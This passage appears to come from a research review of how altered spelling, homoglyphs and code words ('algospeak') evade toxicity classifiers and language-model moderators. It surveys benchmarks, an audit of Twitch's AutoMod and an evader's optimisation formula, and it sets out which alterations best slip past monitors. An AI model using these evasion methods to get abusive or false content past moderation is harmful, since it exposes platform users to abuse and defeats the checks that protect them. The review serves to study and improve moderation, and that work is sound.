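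It therefore makes more sense to measure the loss from 50% than from zero. Perspective was 37 points better than chance on ordinary text and 15 points better on altered text, so it lost about 61% of its advantage. ParaDetox lost 84%. ToxBERT has the smallest relative loss in the table mainly because it started as the weakest detector, but it still lost 47% of its advantage over chance.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. On a balanced set,

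accuracy = (recall + share of harmless texts passed) / 2

Perspective's accuracy of 64.73% could reflect a recall of 29.5% with no false positives, or a higher recall with some false positives. Both are possible because Kang and colleagues altered the harmless comments too, so that a detector could not score well just by treating odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. Altering both kinds of comment makes the test fairer than altering only the toxic ones, but it also means that a moderator cannot tell from accuracy alone how many abusive messages would get through.

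DynEscape may also overstate the typical loss. After altering the comments, Kang and colleagues kept only those that had got past a detector, such as a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. This is a sensible way to find the challenging examples they wanted, but a test made only of successful evasions can't show how often attempts succeed. They also used Perspective's own scores to compile two of their four word lists, so the alterations were partly aimed at Perspective, which still had the highest average of the nine.

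The figures for ordinary text may also be slightly inflated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. DynEscape's comments also come from a Jigsaw competition, so Detoxify may have been trained on the unaltered versions of some of them.

### Alterations that people really wrote

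For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a test from respellings that people had written online, because they doubted that program-generated alterations have all the traits of human ones. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had already presented ANTHRO, an algorithm that extracted over 600,000 human-written variants from real texts.

According to the preprint *NoisyHate* (2023), checks by crowd workers reduced its set of sentences from 2,120 to 1,707 and then to 1,339, a total reduction of 37%. So even when people wrote the original respellings, a researcher cannot assume that every resulting sentence works for other readers.

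The best of the detectors first tested on NoisyHate scored 67.2% at a cut-off of 0.5. Every sentence in NoisyHate is toxic, so accuracy there is the same as recall, and the detector missed about a third of the sentences. The score therefore measures something different from Perspective's 64.73% on DynEscape. NoisyHate can show that a detector misses altered messages, but a high score is not enough to show that a detector is good, because one that flagged every message would score 100% on NoisyHate and 50% on a balanced set.

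Human-written and machine-made alterations differ in several ways, and these differences do not all affect measured accuracy in the same direction. A program that picks letters at random can produce a different word, as with "friend" and "fiend", or scramble a word beyond recognition. *Perturbations in the Wild* makes this objection to earlier attacks and adds that people can easily tell a machine wrote many of the altered texts. Counting unreadable texts as evasions makes a classifier look worse than it is.

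People, by contrast, write to be understood. They also copy spellings from each other, and a widely used spelling is more likely to appear in a classifier's training data. Both habits tend to make human alterations easier to detect. Kang and colleagues describe NoisyHate's alterations as milder than their own.

But people also invent forms that no rule would produce, by drawing on sound, context or a shared joke. A test built from a short list of rules leaves these out and can make a classifier look better than it is. Researchers need both machine-made alterations, which let them vary one thing at a time, and human-written ones, which show what classifiers face in practice.

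Researchers can check whether machine-altered texts are still readable, but the result depends on what they ask. Kang and colleagues had three master's students compare 50 altered texts of each kind with the originals, and the average score for keeping the meaning was 0.88 out of 1. That is reassuring, but altered words are easier to recognise next to the originals, which readers of a post don't have.

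### Old results, and a service about to close

Some of the best-known evidence on altered spelling is now out of date. Soon after Perspective launched in 2017, University of Washington researchers added one letter to a mild insult, and the comment's toxicity score fell from 84% to 20%, according to a press release on Newswise. When Ye and colleagues retested the altered comment in 2022, it scored 88%, slightly higher than the correctly spelled version in the original study.

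This does not mean that Jigsaw had solved the problem. A spelling that had been in the press for years is among the most likely for a developer to fix or for a model to learn from new training data. DynEscape found large losses on other altered spellings four years later. The retest does show that a published example is poor evidence for or against a detector that has changed since.

Users of Perspective did not always know when it had changed. In a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting researchers select a fixed version. Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, and said that these announcements could not cover every update. The review cites a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a large set of prompts used to test language models. The newer version moved about 10,000 prompts from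 toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. It also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

A change of that size is larger than many of the effects of altered spelling that researchers study. If one team scores the original texts in March and another scores the altered ones in October, retraining may explain some or all of the difference. Scoring both versions on the same day avoids this problem, but a later team still can't repeat the measurement on the same model.

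Soon nobody will be able to repeat the test on any version of Perspective. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, and the service closes on December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which will let researchers check many earlier findings and compare new classifiers with a fixed baseline. But after the closure, researchers won't be able to find out how Perspective would have handled a new kind of spelling alteration, because the archive won't contain scores for the newly altered texts.

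Nobody will then be able to repeat DynEscape's tests on Perspective. The result for OpenAI's service may also be hard to reproduce because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing the service's name. Anyone who keeps a copy of the seven fine-tuned models' weights can still run the same test on them.

### Tests in Chinese and Korean

Researchers have also tested altered spelling in languages where it works quite differently. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) presents a Korean dataset with five classes of rule-based alteration. The most detailed results are for Chinese, in which writers can replace a character with one that sounds or looks similar, or split it into its visible parts. All the Chinese tests below used large language models as the classifiers.

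Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, altered about 2,500 toxic sentences in eight ways and tested nine models on them. Four native speakers rated the readability of the altered sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 3. The table shows average detection rates for the unaltered sentences and for four of the eight alterations, with readability ratings for those four. The models' instructions were in Chinese.

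| Kind of alteration | Readability (1–5) | Mean detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86 |
| Traditional characters for simplified ones | 4.5 | 90 |
| Characters split into their parts | 3.5 | 69 |
| First letters of the romanised spelling | 3.5 | 57 |
| Characters that sound the same or similar | 4.2 | 51 |

Replacing characters with others that sound similar was the hardest kind of noise for the models but one of the easier kinds for people. A misspelled English word usually breaks into rare fragments, as "sunnig" did for the German model. But a Chinese word respelled by sound can consist entirely of common characters, so the tokeniser produces nothing unusual. The result may even be a sensible phrase. In one real post, a respelled insult reads literally as a remark that a building is sheltered from the wind, and two language models judged it harmless for that reason.

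Oddly, some models flagged more toxic sentences after Yang and colleagues replaced characters with their traditional forms, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. GPT-4o's detection rate, for example, rose from 81% to 94%. The insults may have been easier to detect in a different script. The models may also have been more likely to flag any text that mixes scripts, including harmless text. Yang and colleagues altered only toxic sentences, so their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

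In another experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on just 10 altered examples raised the share of toxic sentences it caught from 51–73% to 95–99% across three kinds of alteration. But it also raised the share of harmless sentences flagged from 3% to 31%. Measuring only recall (the share of toxic sentences caught), as on NoisyHate, would have missed this increase in false alarms.

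The size of the loss also depended on the language of the instructions, even with the same model and texts. When the instructions were in Chinese, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81% on unaltered sentences to an average of 73% on altered ones. When they were in English, it fell from 77% to an average of 44%.

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* that rules produce only simple, predictable sound substitutions, whereas people often choose characters that sound similar but not identical. They collected 500 real posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network, half of them offensive. Every post contains a word respelled by sound. In the harmless posts, most of these respellings were wordplay or typing errors.

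The best of the seven models, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.672. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor that flagged all 500 posts would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, almost the same F1 as the best model, o3-mini. But o3-mini was far more useful, because it wrongly flagged only 19 of the 250 harmless posts while catching 136 of the 250 offensive ones, a recall of 54.4%. GPT-4o had only 6 false positives but a lower recall of 43.6%. Both models evidently missed respelled insults much more often than they wrongly flagged harmless wordplay. It is uncertain how many of the misses were due to the spelling, because Guo and colleagues did not test the same posts with the usual characters restored.

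Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested alterations based on shape in *SinoGlyphBench*. They gave 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original and altered versions of 980 Chinese texts. Across 176,916 paired evaluations, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points with the altered versions, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Accuracy in sorting the texts into four categories fell by 5.0 points.

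Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time, but the researchers had hand-picked substitutions they thought people would recognise.

Wang and colleagues also varied which part of the text they altered. Changing only the words that decide the label, such as an insult or the name of a target, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Changing only the surrounding words lowered it by 2.1 points, and changing both lowered it by 8.5. Respelling only the offending word therefore has about half the effect of respelling everything. Accuracy fell even when the insults were unaltered, which suggests that unusual characters also disturb a model's judgement of a text more generally.

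Accuracy fell by a net 5 points, but many more decisions changed. After the alteration, the models misjudged 24.3% of the texts they had first judged correctly. On a smaller, more carefully balanced part of the test, they judged about 65% of the original texts correctly. If that rate holds overall, about 16 in every 100 decisions went from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. Some of the "right" answers are debatable, because the two annotators, working independently, agreed only modestly before the researchers settled their differences (a kappa of 0.333, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

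The 5-point loss is far below the losses on DynEscape, but the two results do not show that classifiers have improved over time. Wang and colleagues used newer and larger models, kept altered texts whether or not these had fooled a detector, and counted texts with only the background altered. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require testing old and new classifiers on the same unselected texts.

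### From a test score to a platform

In all these tests, researchers give a classifier a text and record its answer. On a platform, the classifier is only one stage of moderation. A message it misses may still be removed, because a user's report can bring it to a human reviewer who understands the altered word at once. But a user whose post disappears can try another spelling, whereas researchers fix the alterations in advance. The tests measure neither effect, so their results could understate or overstate how well a whole moderation system works.

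They also leave open how common evasion is, and the harm depends heavily on that. If *q* is the share of violating messages with altered spelling, a classifier's overall recall is

recall = (1 − *q*) × recall on ordinary messages + *q* × recall on altered messages

Suppose a classifier's recall is 75% on violating messages with ordinary spelling and 30% on those with altered spelling. If 1% of violating messages are altered, overall recall is 74.6%, a drop the operator would hardly notice. If half are altered, overall recall is 52.5%. DynEscape and the Chinese tests help to estimate the two recall figures, but the researchers chose the mix of messages, so it can't be used to estimate *q*, the share of violating messages that are altered in practice.

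Using real posts does not automatically solve this problem. Guo and colleagues searched for posts with sound substitutions, so the number they found does not measure the share of such posts on RedNote. They also collected comments that were visible on the site, so the set probably contains too few of the respellings that RedNote's own moderation catches. Estimating *q* would require a random sample of everything users submit, including what the platform removes, and usually only the platform has that.

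## Do large language models read through altered spelling?

Developers train large language models on text from much of the web, where typing errors, slang and digits in place of letters are common. Such a model can often recover a respelled word from context and from spelling conventions common in its training data. In the main English experiment on this question, ordinary respellings rarely got past the models, while code words often did. But small models are much worse at recovering altered words, and platforms have an incentive to use them because they cost less to run.

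### How a model recovers a word

The tokeniser usually splits a misspelling into a few odd fragments, which the model can still put back together. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), language models join the fragments of a word into one representation, mainly in their early and middle layers, as if they had an internal dictionary. This dictionary is incomplete, since for 23% of split words the researchers could not find the whole word in the vector of its last fragment.

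In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by splitting quiz questions into single characters. Two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while one with 3 billion lost 31 to 36. The researchers could recover 51–97% of the original tokens from the models' internal vectors. When they erased the recovered words from the early layers onwards, accuracy fell sharply, so the models evidently depend on them.

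Recovery can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 3-billion-parameter model recovered more of the words than the 7-billion-parameter one and still did far worse. The experiment also kept all the letters correct, so it shows only how models handle badly split text.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They chose definitions that each model could already answer, so every model scored 100% without errors. They then inserted stray characters into the most important words of the definition, so that "young" became "youneg". With one such error, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters answered 86%, 93% and 95% correctly.

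The team then switched off the 0.5% of neurons (a model's smallest computing units) that responded most specifically to typing errors. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Models therefore seem to use some of the same neurons to repair spelling and to read correctly spelt text. The neurons in the middle layers appear to draw on the wider sentence, which would help with a word like "sunnig" in a question about today's weather.

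Models also read disguised text more easily when the disguise is familiar. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested models on harmless texts in various ciphers and concluded that they can decode only the methods that occur in their training data. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reviews earlier tests on Chinese and notes that models often rely on memorised substitutions instead of working out each one.

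Large language models may be able to read even uncommon alterations to spelling. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested models on text in which the letters of every word were scrambled. GPT-4 undid about 96% of the scrambling, GPT-3.5 undid 73%, and Falcon-180B, a large open model, undid 13%. Unlike a code word, which may share no letters with the word it replaces, a scrambled word keeps all its letters.

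### Where recovery falls short

Even large models do not always read altered spelling correctly. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 90% to 70%, although it worked through each problem step by step. Moderation may not require as much precision, because a single misread word can make a calculation wrong but may not affect whether a message is recognised as abusive.

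*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could turn text with substituted characters back into standard spelling. GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts exactly and GPT-4 restored 79%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 restored 12%, and the 7-billion-parameter version restored none. Exact restoration is a strict standard, however. The larger Qwen model's output was on average 94% similar to the right answer, which might well be enough to judge a message.

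Small models can also miss the meaning of a request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on the same 300 requests in plain and altered forms. The models misunderstood 0.3% of the plain requests, 0.7% of those with invisible characters, 6.3% of those with homoglyphs, and 36.5% of those with digits in place of letters and emoji after the text. One model mistook a respelling of "step-by-step" for image dimensions.

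The 36.5% figure may be too high, because another language model did most of the labelling and reported misunderstanding more often than a human checker did. Misunderstanding also varied greatly by model. Across all seven forms of the requests, including fully encoded ones, Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 2.9% of requests and Mistral 7B misunderstood 40.4%.

### Respellings and code words compared

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) compared respelling with other kinds of algospeak, which is wording meant to be understood by people but not by moderation software. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each stating a common falsehood about COVID-19, such as that masks starve the brain of oxygen. After confirming that GPT-4o classified every sentence as misinformation, they had it pick the six words in each that most influenced its classification. A researcher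 then altered these words step by step, starting with the most influential.

The team altered each of 20 statements using seven strategies at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, producing 700 altered statements. They tested seven models on these: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

In the detection test, a model had to decide whether a statement contained misinformation, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three runs. In the meaning-recovery test, it had to restore each altered word, and an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the original exceeded 95%.

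GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements at the highest level of respelling. With code words, 80% of the statements escaped detection at level 4.

To compare strategies, Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results and read off a threshold, the level at which the success rate falls to half. One level is roughly one altered word. A low detection threshold means a few changes are enough to get most statements past the model. "Over 5" means the curve did not reach the halfway point within the tested range.

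| Strategy | Detection threshold, GPT-4o-mini | Detection threshold, range over seven models | Recovery threshold, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling that gives an unknown word | over 5 | 4.7 to over 5 | over 5 |
| Spelling by sound | about 5 | 4.4 to over 5 | over 5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 3.4 to over 5 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 3.6 to over 5 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that gives another known word | 4.2 | 3.0 to over 5 | 4.6 |
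| Emoji | 3.8 | 3.1 to over 5 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 or 3.7 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.8 |

Fillies and colleagues say that simple respellings failed because they are familiar. Replacing letters with certain digits follows well-established online rules, and a phonetic spelling such as "Kovit" is close to an ordinary mistake. Maddula found that small models often misunderstood digits in place of letters, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference may be that Maddula converted whole requests, while Fillies and colleagues left at least half of each sentence unchanged.

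A model can also flag a statement without understanding every word of it. With one code word in the statement, GPT-4o-mini restored the original in only 40% of cases, yet it took about three code words before it missed most statements. The rest of the sentence presumably revealed the topic. Similarly, the fitted curves suggest that Llama, Ministral and Qwen failed to restore most words respelled into unknown forms, even though they kept flagging the statements. This reading is tentative because the curves fit poorly.

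The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's code-word threshold as 2.7 in the text and one table, but as 3.7 in the table comparing all seven models. The lower figure fits the other results better. With the steepness printed beside it, a threshold of 2.7 predicts that about 87% of statements escape detection at level 4, while 3.7 would predict about 61%, and the researchers observed 80%. The other six models also have thresholds between 1.7 and 2.7. With either figure, code words are the most evasive strategy against GPT-4o-mini, though at 3.7 they are barely ahead of emoji.

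The recovery results may contain another error, because Ministral and Qwen have identical thresholds to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the team shares its data only with vetted researchers.

All 20 original sentences were false, so the experiment, like NoisyHate, did not measure false positives. A model could flag any odd spelling without lowering its score.

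The experiment's biggest limitation is that it had no human participants. The recovery test used language models in place of human readers, and they are sometimes poor substitutes. A person usually understands a paraphrase at once but may not be able to guess the exact words it replaced, so the paraphrase threshold of 0.8 is probably a poor measure of human understanding. The experiment also covered only one topic, in English, and newer models have since replaced all seven that it tested.

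### The evader's trade-off

Fillies and colleagues also describe the evader's problem mathematically. Let *d* be the level of alteration. Understandability, *U*, is the share of the intended readers who can work out the meaning, and it falls along a logistic curve:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

Here *β* is the level at which half of the readers still understand, and *α* sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher *β*. Detectability, *D*, is the probability that the monitor flags the message. It also tends to fall as *d* rises, and the researchers fitted it with the same kind of curve, whose slope and midpoint can be called *γ* and *δ*. The evader wants readers to understand the message and the monitor to miss it, and so chooses *d* to maximise

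*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

The table works this out with invented numbers for a message with three altered words.

| Case | *α*, *β* | *γ*, *δ* | *U* | *D* | *U*(1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | 1, 6 | 0.5, 8 | 95% | 92% | 7% |
| Code words among strangers | 2, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2% | 32% | 1% |
| Code words within a group that shares them | 1, 6 | 1.5, 2.5 | 95% | 32% | 65% |

Nearly everyone can read the respelled message, usually including the monitor. The code words get past the monitor about two times in three, but strangers don't understand them, so the product of the evasion and comprehension rates is only 1%. Within the group, that product rises to 65% because the readers know the code, while the monitor performs the same. How groups come to share such codes therefore matters at least as much to a moderator as how well the monitor handles spelling.

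The strangers' case also shows that a writer can't always solve the problem by altering less. If both curves are logistic, the product peaks where *α*(1 − *U*) = *γD*. With these numbers the peak is at about 1.3 code words, and even there only 35% of readers understand and the product is 5%. This peak is slightly above *β*, whereas Fillies and colleagues say that the best level is typically just below it, so their rule depends on the shapes of the two curves.

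The product of the two averages overstates the evader's success if the messages that get past the monitor are mostly the ones that readers can't follow. It also leaves out what happens next, such as a suspended account or reports from readers.

### Newer models as moderators

Researchers have also found weaknesses in more recent models. Jian, Cui and colleagues found in *EvoHarmBench* (2026) that tests on fixed texts overstate how robust language-model moderators are when users keep revising their wording. Yang, Malloy and colleagues found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (June 2026) that language-model moderators missed content that people recognise from its visual layout.

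In SinoGlyphBench, the test of 12 recent models on altered Chinese characters, Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that writers might have disguised characters on purpose. The warning raised the share of originally correct verdicts that survived the alteration from 83.6% to 84.6% for characters split into their parts, and from 76.2% to 77.6% for characters containing look-alikes from other scripts. Without the warning, giving the models a picture of the text instead of the text itself raised the share from 76.2% to 80.7% for look-alikes but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for split characters.

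The researchers also tried to locate the errors by asking each model to write down the characters it saw, then its interpretation of the message, and finally its verdict. Depending on how close a match they required, the first error came when reading the characters in 17–34% of responses, when recovering the message in 10–15%, and when giving the verdict in 27–39%.

A model may recover a disguised message and still misjudge it, so better reading alone would not fix the problem. But the altered spelling may not have caused most of these errors, because the models also misjudged about 35% of the unaltered texts.

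### Why smaller classifiers and blocklists stay in use

A platform that could moderate well with a large model may still not want to run it on every message. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, explains that automated moderation must either run very quickly, which limits its accuracy, or run after a post is visible, which limits how much harm it can prevent. Moderation also brings in no direct revenue, so companies always have a reason to keep its cost down. The CoPE team built its labeller on Gemma 2 9B, the model that misunderstood the fewest requests in Maddula's test.

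Specialised moderation models can be as accurate as larger general-purpose models at detecting harmful content overall. In *BELLS-O* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter moderator from the Qwen family caught 94.9% of harmful inputs, with under 1% false positives, in less than 250 milliseconds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model with 120 billion parameters, caught 93.5% and took 724 milliseconds. Better-optimised servers could close part of the speed gap, according to *BELLS-O*.

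*GMP* (2026) found that top models such as GPT-5 tended to score highest on moderation tasks but may be too slow and expensive for real-time use. It suggests that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic.

Methods that might improve a large model's moderation also make it slower. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared models given only a written policy with models also given examples chosen for each post. Adding the examples raised the time per decision from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds for Google's Gemma 4, with little or no gain in accuracy over the best policy-only instructions. With Gemini 3.5, the runs with examples cost $113 to $494, depending on how the researchers chose the examples.

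Restoring altered spelling more accurately also took more tokens. In the SubTokenTest task, GPT-5 restored 91% of texts exactly and GPT-4 restored 79%, but GPT-5 used about 7,700 tokens per text, roughly 23 times GPT-4's 330.

Large language models are taking over work from human reviewers at Meta, so the relevant comparison there is between the cost of running a model and the cost of a reviewer's time. A large model may well look cheap by that measure.

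Operators can also combine the two kinds of model. OpenAI has an internal moderation model, Safety Reasoner, that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that such a model takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. The company therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs it in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

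Blocklists are cheaper still, and a new term takes effect as soon as someone adds it.

But if a cheap classifier chooses what the large model sees, altered spelling can defeat the whole system at the first stage. When the system acts only on messages that both models flag,

overall recall = recall of the small classifier × recall of the large model on what it receives

Suppose the small classifier catches 98% of violating messages with ordinary spelling and 60% of those with altered spelling, and the large model catches 95% and 90%, respectively, of those passed to it. Overall recall is then 93% for ordinary spelling but only 54% for altered spelling, even though the large model handles both well. The operator can lower the small classifier's threshold and use the large model to filter out the extra false positives, but each additional message requires another run of the expensive model.

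## What happens on live platforms?

Outsiders can rarely test a platform's moderation software, because their test messages would reach real users. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts. Only Reddit and Twitch offered both a closed space for testing and advanced moderation tools. The team chose to test Twitch's chat filter, AutoMod.

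### An audit of AutoMod

The researchers set up streams that only they could see. One program posted comments in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third received AutoMod's notices about comments it had withheld. They sent over 107,000 English comments from four research datasets, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting. Across all experiments, they sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

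| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful comments caught (recall, %) | Harmless comments flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19 | 9 |
| DynaHate | Comments that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41 | 41 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements, mostly without slurs | 7 | 2 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts that imply hatred | 6 | 3 |
| All four | | 22 | 16 |

AutoMod's recall was only 22%, and it also flagged 16% of harmless comments, so a flag is weak evidence that a comment is hateful. On DynaHate it flagged hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, which is no better than chance. That dataset is unusually hard by design, but AutoMod also caught only 19% of the SBIC posts that every annotator had judged offensive.

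Seven general-purpose language models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters, did better when the researchers gave them Twitch's rules and asked for a decision. Moderation of live chat has to be almost immediate, which may be why Twitch uses something simpler.

### What AutoMod reacts to

Smaller experiments suggest that AutoMod reacts mainly to particular words. The researchers took 110 offensive but slur-free comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the neutral group name in each with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110.

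They also tested harmless uses of sensitive words. They asked GPT-4o for ten educational, affectionate or neutral sentences for each of 20 words or phrases, none of them a slur. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such words where the intent is clearly empowering or affectionate. The researchers picked these words because they were sensitive, so these rates don't show how often AutoMod wrongly flags ordinary chat.

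In the third test, on spelling, GPT-4o wrote sentences around 50 sensitive words or phrases, first unaltered and then with six kinds of alteration. AutoMod flagged all 50 unaltered versions but only 51 of the 300 altered ones (17%). Its detection rate was 42% for the least effective kind of alteration, between 14% and 22% for three others, and 4% and 0% for the remaining two. Some of the alterations would also slow down a human reader, so not every miss is a successful evasion.

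The exceptions were a few very common slurs, which AutoMod recognised in every form but one. Twitch may have added their variants to a list, or its model's training data may have included many of them.

AutoMod probably misses hateful comments and flags friendly ones for the same reason, which is that it relies on individual words. Such a filter misses hateful comments that avoid those words and flags friendly ones that contain them. This is consistent with Twitch's description of AutoMod as machine learning, because a trained classifier can rely on single words as heavily as a word list does. Some messages also disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and the researchers suspect that Twitch runs a separate blocklist at that stage.

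A stricter setting does not help much with this problem. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised recall from 6.31% to 6.42% but added 9 percentage points to the share of harmless sentences flagged.

No human moderators took part in the audit, although on a real channel they could correct some of AutoMod's mistakes. The researchers informed Twitch before publishing, and Twitch may have changed the filter since.

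### Why harmless users respell words

A filter that reacts to words gives people who use them harmlessly the same reason to respell them as abusers have. Creators have described doing this for years. By 2023, TikTok creators were telling interviewers that they used algospeak mainly to reach their audience despite moderation they considered inconsistent and biased, according to the literature review in Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (2026).

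*It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame* (Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 sex educators who post on TikTok and Instagram. Misspellings and code words helped the educators get past moderation, but also reinforced the stigma around sex and made the educators look less professional. They complained that the platforms restricted educational posts while leaving up harassment and hate speech, which resembles what the auditors measured on Twitch.

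A researcher interviewed in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) says that people of all backgrounds censor their wording on TikTok, but that those most afraid of suppression mainly belong to marginalised groups. In interviews reported in the journal First Monday (2026), 20 TikTok creators from historically disempowered groups said they saw consistent patterns in how the platform's algorithms responded to their visible identity and to talk of social justice. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), an interviewee blames the loss of a Facebook Marketplace account on the word "trans" in the profile.

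These accounts are better evidence of what creators believe than of what the software does. A creator whose video does badly can't easily tell whether an algorithm suppressed it or viewers didn't like it. The digital-rights group EFF says creators rely on folk theories because platforms are secretive about moderation.

YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny that they keep lists of banned words, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). The report also gives reasons to be cautious about these denials. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were poor, disabled or LGBTQ+, a practice TikTok said it had already ended. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025.

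Sometimes, though, users respell or rename things when there is no sign that platforms are suppressing them. In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were hiding news of the protests. Viewers enjoyed understanding the code, which made the "festival" videos more popular than plain ones, and that popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

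A Slovak study of 450 Instagram posts from nine sex-education accounts, reported by Rewire News Group, casts doubt on whether algospeak makes posts more visible. The result is tentative because the sample of accounts was small and the researchers counted likes, comments and shares, which are only a rough guide to how many people Instagram showed a post to.

Zhao measured the habit on a much larger scale, using 200,913 Chinese film summaries from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also post on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Using a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms, Zhao found at least one altered word in about 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos. The true figures are probably higher, because Zhao counted only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters.

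Even so, creators altered only 2.7% of the uses of these words across all topics combined, and 5.5% for words about killing, the most frequently altered topic. Creators also seem to disagree with the commercial tools that some of them use to check for risky words. In a sample of captions, two such tools together flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left unchanged.

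Liang Li, a vice president of Douyin, has said that its word restrictions apply to e-commerce rather than ordinary users, and that many words are only rumoured to be sensitive. Zhao concludes that algospeak depends more on what users believe about moderation than on what platforms moderate. The evidence fits this conclusion but can't confirm it, because Zhao could observe the captions but not Douyin's decisions about them.

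### Altered spelling in real posts

Facebook has disclosed some of the altered text it finds. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, three of the four of whom worked at Facebook, lists ten kinds, drawn from earlier research and public Facebook posts. The Facebook posts were engagement bait, which urges readers to like, comment or share. Facebook shows such posts to fewer people when it detects them, and some users respell even mild phrases such as "please like and share".

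The team measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bait post a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. Altered text lowered the AUC of a conventional classifier from 0.76 to 0.64, erasing nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The AUC of a version that cleaned the text first fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. These results don't measure how common altered posts are on Facebook.

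Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, looked for hate speech disguised with homoglyphs. They took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, and searched Twitter for the altered words in December 2022. The search returned 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, with an average of 17 non-Latin characters per tweet. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 700 and judged 40% of them to be hate speech, most of it misogynistic. Nearly all the rest were offensive but not hateful.

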